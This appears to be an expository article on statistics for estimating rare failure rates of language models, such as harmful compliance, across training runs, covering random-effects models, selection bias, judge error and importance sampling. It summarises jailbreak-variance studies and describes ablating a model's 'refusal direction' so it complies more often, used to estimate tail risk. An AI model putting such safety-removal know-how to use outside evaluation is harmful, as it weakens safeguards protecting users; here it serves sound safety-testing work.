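# Estimating how much rare failure rates vary between training runs, with hierarchical and random-effects models

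## Two sources of uncertainty about a rare failure rate

Large language models sometimes produce outputs that their developers have tried to train them not to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. A model's failure rate is the probability that it produces a specified kind of bad output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. This rate may be one in a thousand or one in a million for a carefully trained model. Developers estimate it by giving the model many inputs and counting the failures.

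The model under test comes from one training run, which is a complete execution of a training recipe. The recipe is everything that defines the training except its randomness: the data, architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and procedure. Because training is partly random, a second run of the same recipe produces a different model, whose failure rate may be higher or lower.

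A measured failure rate is therefore uncertain for two reasons. The tester has seen only finitely many of the model's outputs, and the developer has seen only a few of the models, often just one, that the training recipe could have produced. Medical researchers face much the same problem when they pool clinical trials whose true effects differ, and their random-effects (or hierarchical) models apply to training runs with little change.

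### The failure rate of one model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity formally for one given model, one input distribution and one yes-or-no property of outputs: it is the probability that the model's output has the property when the input comes from the distribution. Call it p. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently, takes one output for each and finds x failures. Then x follows the binomial distribution:

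P(x failures) = (n choose x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

The natural estimate of p is x/n, but for rare failures it is a poor guide on its own. A model that fails once in a thousand outputs has a 37% chance of producing no failures in a test of 1,000. Testers therefore also want an upper limit. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 5%. When x = 0, that probability is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

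This is the rule of three. A test of 1,000 outputs with no failures gives a limit of 0.3%, and a test of 10,000 with none gives 0.03%. Two failures among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 0.063%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for series of more than 30 patients. The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is useless when there are no failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. It is also unreliable more generally. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage is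 erratic and that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe can't be trusted.

A test with no failures in n random inputs can't distinguish between rates far below 1/n. Wu and Hilton studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method 65,536 calls to the model. Zero failures in that many random inputs gives an upper limit near 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, whether the true rate is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

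The second restriction is that the p in the binomial formula belongs to one set of trained weights, and testing more outputs doesn't change that. The "95%" means that if the tester repeated the test on those same weights, with fresh outputs each time, the limit would fall below the model's true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. These repetitions don't include retraining, so the limit gives no information about what the failure rate would be after retraining.

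Suppose a training recipe has a 90% chance of producing a model that fails once in 100,000 outputs and a 10% chance of producing one that fails once in 100. A developer trains one model, tests it on 10,000 outputs and finds no failures. The upper limit of 0.03% is correct, since the model is almost certainly the first kind, with a true failure rate thirty times lower. But a second model trained with the same recipe would have a 10% chance of a failure rate more than thirty times above the limit. Testing the first model on another million outputs would not change that chance or show how large it is.

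### Training seeds and sampling seeds

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence. For a language model, the training seed fixes the controlled randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The sampling seed fixes the randomness in the finished model's outputs, which arises because the model picks each next word at random, with some words more likely than others. A model's failure rate, p, stays the same when the sampling seed changes, but a new training seed produces a new model with its own p.

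The "seed variance" reported in papers is often sampling variance. For example, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) has a section titled "Seed Variance in Evaluation", which reports results for nine finished models run under 20 seeds each on mathematics benchmarks. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and were least stable on the two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 questions. Much of that variation is binomial sampling error, which is large when there are few questions.

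*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the same kind of study in safety research. It put 876 harmful requests to four fixed models, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of words is). An automated judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed across the twenty responses. A few of these changes occurred because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. The rest are a serious problem for anyone who scores a model on one response per request, but they can occur without any difference between models. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, five responses will have mixed labels 41% of the time. Larsen did not retrain any of the four models, so the study did not measure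 how retrained versions would behave.

On the training side, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varies the seed of pretraining, the long earlier stage in which a model learns from general text.

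Even studies that retrain models use "seed" differently. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines "seed noise" as the standard deviation of final scores over several training runs of one configuration, but counts the effect of data order separately. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a fine-tuning seed sets both the parameter initialisation and the batch order. The best way to tell which kind of variance a paper measured is to check whether more than one model was trained.

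Researchers usually don't repeat training with different seeds because each new seed requires another training run, whereas a new sampling seed requires only another pass through the test. *Signal and Noise* says that measuring seed noise directly is too expensive at large scale, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare for the same reason.

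### A model with two levels

To model both sources of uncertainty together, let p_j be the failure rate of run j. The training recipe defines a population of possible runs, whose failure rates have mean μ and between-run variance τ². Training a model amounts to drawing one p_j from this population. If we then test the model on n outputs, the number of failures x_j, given p_j, is binomial with parameters n and p_j. So far, we have assumed no particular shape for the distribution of rates.

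How much will the measured rate x_j/n vary from one run to the next? The law of total variance splits the answer into the average variance within a run and the variance of the runs' true rates:

Var(x_j/n) = E[p_j(1 − p_j)]/n + Var(p_j)

The variance of p_j is τ² by definition. For the other part, E[p_j²] = μ² + τ², so E[p_j(1 − p_j)] = μ(1 − μ) − τ². Substituting this and collecting the terms in τ² gives

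Var(x_j/n) = μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − 1/n)τ²

The term μ(1 − μ)/n is the sampling variance that measured rates would have if every run had the same failure rate μ. The term (1 − 1/n)τ² is the extra variance caused by differences between runs, and statisticians call such extra variance overdispersion. It is zero when there is only one output per run (n = 1), so single outputs from many runs can be used to estimate μ but not τ². As n grows, the sampling term falls towards zero and the between-run term rises towards τ².

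In the invented recipe, where one run in ten is bad, μ is about 0.10% and τ about 0.30%. The variances come out as follows, in units of one millionth:

| Outputs per run (n) | Sampling term | Between-run term | Standard deviation of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.08 | 8.89 | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 8.97 | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 8.98 | 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 8.98 | 0.30% |

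Testing a hundred times as many outputs, 100,000 instead of 1,000, lowers the standard deviation by 5%. Averaging over several independent runs divides both the sampling variance and the between-run variance by the number of runs.

The recipe is invented, so it can't show whether the between-run term matters as much in practice. The cleanest measurement comes from image generation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image model with 25 training seeds and evaluated each resulting model with 10 sampling seeds. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score for how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. The standard deviation was 0.137 among evaluations of one model and 0.438 among the averages of the 25 models. Squaring these figures to compare variances shows that the training run accounts for about nine tenths of the variance of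 a single evaluation. Dufour and colleagues point out that ten times as many evaluations of one model would shrink the 0.137 by a factor of about 3.2 but leave the 0.438 unchanged.

Language models have fewer results, and those results are less consistent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning configuration with three different seeds, and accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than it had changed with any change of data or recipe in the study. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found much less variation. Its scores on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three independent training runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.2 points when only the sampling seed changed. Three runs are too few for either study to estimate τ precisely. All of these figures also measure average quality or accuracy, and a τ for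 accuracy can't be used as the τ for a rare failure.

### What the model assumes about runs

The two-level model assumes that runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order or identity carries no information about their failure rates. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, define this formally for medical studies as the joint probability distribution of the underlying effects staying the same however the labels 1 to k are shuffled. For training runs, this means that someone who knew everything about five runs except their test results would have no reason to expect run 2 to have a higher failure rate than run 4.

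The assumption allows failure rates to differ widely between runs. Under broad conditions, as Higgins and colleagues explain, it implies that the rates behave as independent draws from one common distribution, which the two-level model requires.

Runs are not exchangeable if the analyst knows something in advance that separates them. For example, if a hardware fault interrupted one run and the developer restarted it with altered settings, that run is no longer interchangeable with the rest. Selection also breaks exchangeability. If a developer trains five models and releases the one with the fewest failures, knowing which model was released gives information about its failure rate, and its measured rate will tend to be lower than its true rate. When the runs differ in a known variable, Higgins and colleagues recommend partial exchangeability, in which the analyst models the effect of that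 variable and treats only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

Training runs are in one respect an easier case than clinical trials. Runs of the same recipe with different random seeds are draws from a real population, provided that the developer picks the seeds blindly and keeps every run. In a medical meta-analysis, the population of studies is imaginary, and researchers design each study in light of earlier ones.

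### Three claims that one test result can suggest

"Our model fails less than 0.03% of the time" is a claim about p_j, the failure rate of this run. A test of 10,000 outputs with no failures supports it, and testing more outputs from the same model makes the estimate more precise. A claim about the average run is about μ, the mean failure rate of models trained by this recipe. A claim about the next run is about the failure rate of a retrained model that does not exist yet, which is a new draw from the population. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the same three quantities in medicine: the effect in a particular study, the mean effect, and the predicted effect in a new study.

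In the invented recipe, the developer whose test found no failures is right to use 0.03% for this run. That figure is wrong for the average run, which has a rate of 0.10%. For the next run, it has a nine in ten chance of holding and a one in ten chance of being too low by a factor of more than thirty.

Claims about the average and claims about the next run are the easier pair to confuse, because both extend beyond the tested model and require several runs. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the danger with two sets of trials. One contains eight real trials with no detectable differences between their effects. The other contains 80 imaginary trials with very different effects, constructed so that both sets give the same estimated mean and standard error. A reader who saw only those two numbers could not tell the sets apart. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects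 meta-analysis* describes reporting only these two numbers as a problem, and as still the convention for random-effects analyses.

Testing more runs can make the uncertainty about μ as small as the developer wants, but it does not reduce τ, so a limit on the next run's failure rate always has to allow for τ. After 1,000 runs of the invented recipe, with 10,000 outputs from each, the developer would know the average failure rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, but there would still be a one in ten chance that the 1,001st run had a 1% failure rate.

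## Deciding which population of runs the claim is about

A limit on the next run's failure rate means little until the developer says what counts as the next run. Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own randomness, and a developer who "retrains" a model may repeat both or only post-training.

### What "retrained" can mean

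Retraining takes the least compute when a developer keeps the base model and repeats post-training with a new seed. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model and about 30 to post-train it. A developer can also start again from random weights, pretrain on the same data and then post-train. This redraws everything that is random in the recipe, and it is what counts as a new run in the two-level model. People also call a model "retrained" when it has newer data, a different learning rate or extra safety examples. That model comes from a changed recipe, so it isn't a draw from the old population.

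A company that releases regular updates built on one base model mainly needs to know how much failure rates vary between post-training runs. Someone who claims that a recipe produces safe models no matter who follows it also has to account for variation between pretraining runs.

### The nested model

Let p_rbs be the failure rate of the model that comes from recipe r, pretraining run b and post-training run s:

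p_rbs = μ + R_r + B_rb + S_rbs

Here μ is the average failure rate over all the recipes under consideration. R_r is the difference between recipe r's average and μ, B_rb is the further shift due to the pretraining run, and S_rbs is the shift due to the post-training run. These three terms have mean zero and variances σ_R², σ_B² and σ_S². Each output of the finished model is a failure with probability p_rbs. Statisticians call this structure nested, because each post-training run belongs to one base model and each base model to one recipe. For rare failures, the same structure works better on the log-odds scale, where adding shifts can't produce a negative rate.

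Retraining redraws some of these terms and keeps the others:

| What the developer repeats | Kept | Redrawn | Variance among the new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, on the same base model | R, B | S | σ_S² |
| Pretraining on the same data, then post-training | R | B, S | σ_B² + σ_S² |
| Everything, with another recipe from the same family | none | R, B, S | σ_R² + σ_B² + σ_S² |

The between-run variance τ² of the two-level model is σ_B² + σ_S². A developer who post-trains one base model five times and tests all five copies learns only about σ_S². The copies share the same B, so their failure rates can agree closely yet all be far from the rate another pretraining run would give. A limit calculated from the five copies can hold for a sixth, but for a new pretraining run it will fail more often than its stated 5%.

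The term R_r is a random draw only if the recipes resemble a sample from some family, such as the same web text filtered in different ways. A change a developer makes on purpose is not random in this sense.

### Variance among 150 models

Chang and colleagues trained models in this nested arrangement. They took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds each. Each data recipe is a different pretraining corpus, and the rest of the training setup stayed the same. The researchers post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, changing only the seed that sets the order of the training examples. They then sampled 20 responses per prompt from each of the 150 resulting models, using 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request. An automated judge, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal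 or not.

They split the variance of the models' average non-refusal rates as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Source of variation | Share of variance between models | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% (12 to 70%) | 3.5 |
| Base model within its data recipe | 32% (16 to 59%) | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed within its base model | 19% (11 to 37%) | 2.1 |
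| Sampling of responses | not included | 0.15 |

The shares are for rates corrected for the judge's errors, while the standard deviations are for uncorrected rates. The correction changes the shares by only one or two points. Sampling noise is negligible because each model has about 64,000 responses.

The order of the shares is much less certain. The interval for the data recipe contains the base model's share, and when a second automated judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the same responses, the base model's share was larger, at 49% against 23% for the data recipe. On benign prompts, where a refusal is the mistake, the base model's share was 72%. Chang and colleagues claim an order only for benign prompts. But training randomness accounts for a large part of the variance with either judge, about half with WildGuard and about three quarters with Qwen3Guard.

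For someone who tests a single model, the relevant figure is the standard error of that model's rate as an estimate of its data recipe's average. With n_B base models and n_S post-training runs on each, the squared standard error is

σ_B²/n_B + σ_S²/(n_B · n_S)

One model gives an error of 3.44 points. Post-training the same base model four times lowers this only to 2.93, because the first term in the formula doesn't shrink. Two base models with one post-training run each give 2.43, and three give 1.99. Under this formula, getting the error down to one point takes at least eight base models, however many times each is post-trained. The error is about as large as the differences between data recipes. In 23.4% of comparisons between two recipes using one model from each, the order was the reverse of that given by the six-model averages.

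Runs differ more in which prompts they fail on than in their average failure rate. Chang and colleagues measured each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt. The mean correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same base model, 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two different data recipes. So a new pretraining run on the same data changes the pattern of failures nearly as much as one on different data. The team had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the seed.

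Of the prompts that drew a non-refusal from one model at least nine times in ten, 75% did the same with another model from the same base model, but only 61% did so with a model from a new pretraining run. A developer's list of failures from an old model is therefore an incomplete guide to the new one. These differences on individual prompts also suggest that 3.44 points is too small a figure for narrower input distributions, because many of the differences between runs cancel in an average over 3,212 prompts.

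The study has serious limits as evidence about rare failures. Its largest models have one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and all of them come from one family of pretraining runs with one post-training procedure. The judge, WildGuard, was also inaccurate. In an audit of 400 responses, human readers agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The audit had about 16 responses per data recipe, too few to show whether the judge's errors differ between recipes, and any such difference would count as variance between recipes.

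Even the corrected rate is too high to count as rare. The standard deviation of 3.44 points is about 7% of the 52.8% average, while in the invented recipe with one bad run in ten, the standard deviation was three times the average. These 150 models don't show which ratio is closer to the true one for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

There is less evidence for larger models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two training seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8.0 points for needless refusals on one benchmark. Both seeds start from the same pretrained model, so these differences don't measure σ_B, and two seeds provide very little information about σ_S.

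### When the recipe changes

Chang and colleagues also deliberately changed part of the recipe, replacing the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public collections. For the three base models of their main data recipe, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% on the judge's scale, although the team had predicted a rise. This 24-point drop is about seven times the standard deviation between data recipes. The rate also fell for two other data recipes, by 14 and 16 points. On individual prompts, models that shared a base model but had different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate pretraining runs with the same safety data.

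A variance estimated from siblings of the old recipe therefore puts no limit on the failure rates a changed recipe could produce. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of published models, found that refusal and compliance rates are more stable across the generations of one model family than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, harmful compliance on one benchmark stayed below 0.12%. But the audit acknowledges that its data can't establish whether this stability will last, since that depends on developers keeping the same aims in post-training. Staying below 0.12% is also weak evidence of stability for rare failures, because a rate could rise a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, and still be under that ceiling.

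### Why the same seed gives a different model

Reusing the old model's seed may not reproduce the model, because the seed doesn't control all the randomness in training. Graphics processors can add up a long list of numbers in a different order from one execution to the next, and because they round at each step, the sums can differ very slightly.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed how much such tiny differences matter. They trained a small image classifier twice with all randomness fixed, but changed one initial weight in the second run by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one model had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, though both ended near 90%. Over 100 runs that differed only in which weight had the changed bit, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21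 percentage points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When all sources of randomness varied, the figures were 0.26 points and 10.7%. The results were similar for a small language model. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, the changed bit did not alter any test predictions, so the amplification comes from training networks with several layers.

Any source of randomness that changes the weights, even slightly, can therefore produce about as much variation as a new seed. Summers and Dinneen could turn off the randomness in their low-level software, which made the software about 15% slower, but they could not control that randomness with a seed.

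Researchers disagree about how long training remains this sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that very small disturbances reliably make identical runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, and that the effect fades quickly afterwards. Summers and Dinneen saw no especially sensitive early phase. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let them vary, the final models differed almost as much as when they varied from the start. Their runs kept receiving new randomness until the end of training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

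Chang and colleagues tested whether repeating pretraining with the same seed changes safety behaviour. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware, after checking that the initial weights were identical. In a separate short test, runs with the same seed had different weights after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed would be. After post-training, models from the three same-seed runs had a mean correlation of 0.844 across prompts. The mean correlation was 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Most of the effect of a new pretraining run therefore remains even when the seed stays the same. The two reruns, which shared hardware and software, did not agree detectably better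 with each other than with the original.

Post-training is much more repeatable. When the researchers post-trained twelve models again from the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how they split the work across processors, each new model correlated with the original at 0.9999. Average non-refusal rates moved by less than one point. This fits the finding that sensitivity fades as training proceeds, but post-training is also much shorter, so small differences may have less time to grow.

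In the nested model, a pretraining rerun with the old seed is close to a fresh draw of B, so a developer who loses the stored weights can't rely on the seed to recover the model. Fully deterministic training on the same hardware and software could recover it, but getting the same model again would add no information about the population.

### Selection among runs

All of these variances assume that the analyst sees runs regardless of how they turned out. Developers have good reasons to set some runs aside because of their results, and the effect on an upper limit depends on which runs those are.

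Releasing the best of several runs biases both the measured failure rate and its upper limit downwards. Suppose five runs all have a true failure rate just above 0.03%, and the developer tests each on 10,000 outputs. Each run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, which would give an upper limit of 0.03%, slightly below the true rate. The chance that at least one of the five shows none is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and the developer would then release a run whose upper limit is too low. Retesting the chosen model on fresh outputs, and using only the new results, removes this bias for the released model.

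A fresh test of the released model doesn't help with a claim about the next run. In the invented recipe, five runs include at least one bad model 41% of the time, and a bad model would show about 100 failures in 10,000 outputs. The limit for a new run has to use all five runs, because reporting only the released model leaves out the best available evidence about the recipe.

Selection can still make the released model safer. If the developer commits to training five models every time and releasing the best, all five will be bad only once in 100,000 attempts. The population then consists of best-of-five releases, and a limit for it doesn't apply to a single retrained model. In either case, the record should contain the number of runs, each run's failure count and number of outputs, and the rule for choosing among the runs.

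The same applies to choosing a stopping point within a run. *Safety for Whom?* recommends choosing it from the measured balance of safety and usability, rather than always taking the final model. This is reasonable, and the recipe can include a fixed rule for making the choice. But the outputs used to make the choice give too low a failure rate, so the final estimate needs separate outputs.

The effect of discarding a run depends on why it was discarded. If a power cut ended the run, losing it leaves less data but introduces no bias. If the developer stopped it because its safety results looked bad, the estimated average, the estimated between-run variance and the limit for the next run will all be too low. Discarding runs can also make the estimated average too high. A developer who discards models for being unhelpful may be removing those that refuse nearly everything, and the remaining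 runs will then have higher failure rates than the full population. The record should list every run that was started, when and why it ended, and whether anyone had seen safety results by then. If a discarded run left a usable model, it is better to test that model than to guess its failure rate.

It is sometimes unclear whether an interrupted or relocated run still belongs with the others. For their pretraining reruns, Chang and colleagues compared each new run's loss and benchmark average with the mean of the three original runs. They divided the difference by σ√(1 + 1/3), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and the 1/3 accounts for the uncertainty in a mean of three. The largest result was 1.60, within their threshold of 2. This check can expose a broken run, but it compares general quality, and two runs of similar quality can still have different rates of a rare failure.

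Changes made after a bad result are the hardest to handle, because they alter the recipe and select among results at the same time. Suppose a recipe has a one in ten chance of producing a bad run. The first run is bad, so the developer lowers the learning rate, which makes no difference to the risk. The second run still has a 90% chance of being good, and if it is, the developer will probably conclude that the change worked, even though the third run still has a one in ten chance of being bad.

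Pooling runs from before and after a helpful change will usually make the limit for the new recipe too high, and pooling them across a harmful change will usually make it too low. Dropping the old runs avoids that error, but the limit will still be too low if the developer keeps adjusting until a run passes and then reports only that run. It is safer to stop changing the recipe, train several new runs with it and count all of them. If the change was to train on prompts that had caused failures, the new test also needs different prompts, because improvement on the old ones may not extend to the rest of the input distribution.

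The record should give each version of the recipe, the result that prompted each change, and which runs belong to which version. Chang and colleagues show this kind of openness in their list of departures from their plan. When one check of their post-training missed its tolerance on one of seven prompt sources, the plan required them to stop and investigate. They report there that they continued before they had found the cause.

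## Measuring the failure rate of each run

Failure rates measured on different runs are comparable only if the runs are tested in the same way. Before testing any run, the tester should choose the input distribution, the sampling settings, the definition of a failure and the judge that labels outputs, and keep them the same for every run.

### The measurement protocol

The sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum output length and any standing instructions that precede the user's prompt. The number of outputs per prompt matters too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When they took only the most probable output, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, Llama produced at least one harmful output for 74.0%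 of requests and Qwen for 63.9%, although Llama had looked safer with fewer outputs. The share of prompts with at least one failure is therefore not a failure rate, because it depends on the number of outputs per prompt, and changing that number can change how models rank.

Defining a failure requires a threshold. Angell and colleagues used a judge model to score each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A tester who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make the runs look more or less alike.

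Using the same prompts for every run also helps. An unlucky draw of prompts then shifts all the measured rates, and part of that shift cancels when the tester compares runs, though not when the tester averages them.

The record should hold the number of outputs and failures for each run on each prompt, along with the outputs themselves so that people can relabel them later. The counts should be separate for each prompt because twenty failures spread over twenty prompts are very different evidence about the failure rate from twenty failures on one prompt.

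### Why repeated outputs to one prompt count for less

Let q_i be the probability that a run's model fails on prompt i. Over the input distribution, q_i has a mean of p, the run's failure rate, and a variance of v. If the tester draws m prompts and takes k outputs for each, the measured rate has variance

v/m + (p(1 − p) − v)/(mk)

The term v/m comes from the choice of prompts, and more outputs per prompt don't reduce it. Writing ρ for v/(p(1 − p)), which is the correlation between the failure indicators of two outputs to the same prompt, turns the variance into

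p(1 − p)/(mk) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The mk outputs are therefore worth only mk/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] outputs to different prompts.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 0.1% and ρ is about 0.1. A test of 100 prompts with 100 outputs each produces 10,000 outputs, but it estimates the failure rate only about as precisely as 925 outputs, each to a different prompt. There is also a 37% chance that the 100 prompts include none that can cause a failure. The tester would then see no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. With one output for each of 10,000 different prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is about one in 20,000.

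Real prompts can differ by much more than this. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of their requests 25 times each. The rewordings weren't designed to trick the tested model, but the estimated probability of a harmful output often differed between wordings by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Sampling many outputs for one wording would have shown very little about the others.

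For a fixed number of outputs, one output per prompt gives the most precise estimate of p. Sampling several outputs per prompt is useful when good prompts are scarce or when the tester wants to identify which prompts cause failures. If the claim concerns only a fixed list of prompts and the tester samples each of them equally often, the term v/m disappears.

### Judge error

People can't read hundreds of thousands of outputs, so testers usually have a language model label them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a judge by its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and its specificity, the probability that it passes a harmless output. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The rate at which the judge flags outputs is then

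measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of the bias of the uncorrected rate.

When failures are rare, the term with f can dominate. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags one in a thousand harmless outputs. A run with a true rate of 0.0001 then has a measured rate of about 0.0011, and a run with a true rate of 0.0005 has a measured rate of about 0.0015. The second run fails five times as often as the first but appears to fail only 1.4 times as often. About 91% of the outputs flagged in the first run are harmless.

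If the judge's false positive rate, f, is the same for every run, it adds nearly the same amount to each measured rate and barely changes the absolute differences between runs. But f may depend on a model's style. One run's model might refuse in a single sentence while another's explains the danger at length first, and the judge might mistake some of these explanations for help. Suppose both runs have a true failure rate of 0.0001, but f is 0.0005 for one and 0.0020 for the other. The measured rates are then 0.0006 and 0.0021, so two equally safe runs appear to differ by a factor of 3.5.

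This creates false between-run variance. When s is close to 1 and the false-positive rates are unrelated to the true rates, the apparent between-run variance is about τ² plus the variance of f. Testing more outputs from each run does not reduce the variance of f.

Relabelling some outputs by hand can correct both problems. The Rogan–Gladen estimator solves the equation above for p:

p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

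The tester estimates s and f from outputs that both a human and the judge have labeled. When failures are rare, the estimate of f must be very precise. A judge with f = 0.001 flags about ten of 10,000 harmless outputs, so the estimate of f has a standard error of about 0.0003, three times the failure rate of the safer run in the example.

Relabeling every flagged output is more efficient. In a test of 100,000 outputs per run, the judge flags about 110 outputs from the run with a rate of 0.0001 and about 150 from the run with a rate of 0.0005. People who read all 260 will find about 10 real failures from the first run and 50 from the second, which restores the fivefold difference. Relabeling also removes false positives when f differs between runs, because people check each run's own flagged outputs.

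The tester also needs a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, taken separately for each run. If the sample is one output in a hundred, each missed failure in it stands for a hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also reviews a correction called prediction-powered inference, which uses the same idea. It starts from the judge's rate on all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the relabelled sample.

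Missed failures are harder to correct for. If readers check 1,000 passed outputs and find no failures, the upper limit on the rate of missed failures is still 0.3%, far above the rates in the example. Where the judge gives scores, the tester can sample more heavily from outputs just below the threshold and weight each sampled output by the inverse of its chance of selection. The readers shouldn't know which run an output came from. The number of labels per run also matters. Chang and colleagues' audit of their judge averaged fewer than three labels per model.

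### Importance sampling

If a model fails once in ten million outputs, a tester would need 100 million outputs from each run to see about ten failures. Importance sampling reduces this number by sampling from a substitute distribution in which failures are common and weighting each failure to correct for the change. If another model would produce a certain harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶ and the substitute produces it with probability 10⁻², each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁴ of a failure. The average of these weights, with harmless outputs counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate if the substitute can produce every harmful output the tested model can.

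Angell and colleagues built the substitute from the tested model itself:

1. They recorded the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages. Removing part of this "refusal direction" from the activations makes the model comply more often.
2. They kept this unsafe version close to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few words.
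3. They used 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the change, the mixing share and the switching point.
4. They sampled outputs from the chosen version for every request, had the judge label them, and averaged the weighted failures.

The estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 outputs per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. But the comparison left out requests with no failures among the 10,000 outputs, so it can't confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴, some of which Angell and colleagues report as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors affect its estimates. The flagged outputs that are weighted most heavily in the estimate are worth checking first, because one false positive among them can dominate it.

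These are probabilities for single prompts. A run's failure rate is their average over the input distribution, so the tester still needs many prompts.

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to inputs instead. Their small models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and a "failure" meant choosing a particular target token. One of their methods used gradients to find input tokens that made the target token more likely, then sampled those more often. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. Both methods depend on finding inputs that cause the failure, and the estimate is zero if the search finds none.

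### Activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate probabilities without finding any failing input. Their best method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that pushes the model towards the target output and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false.

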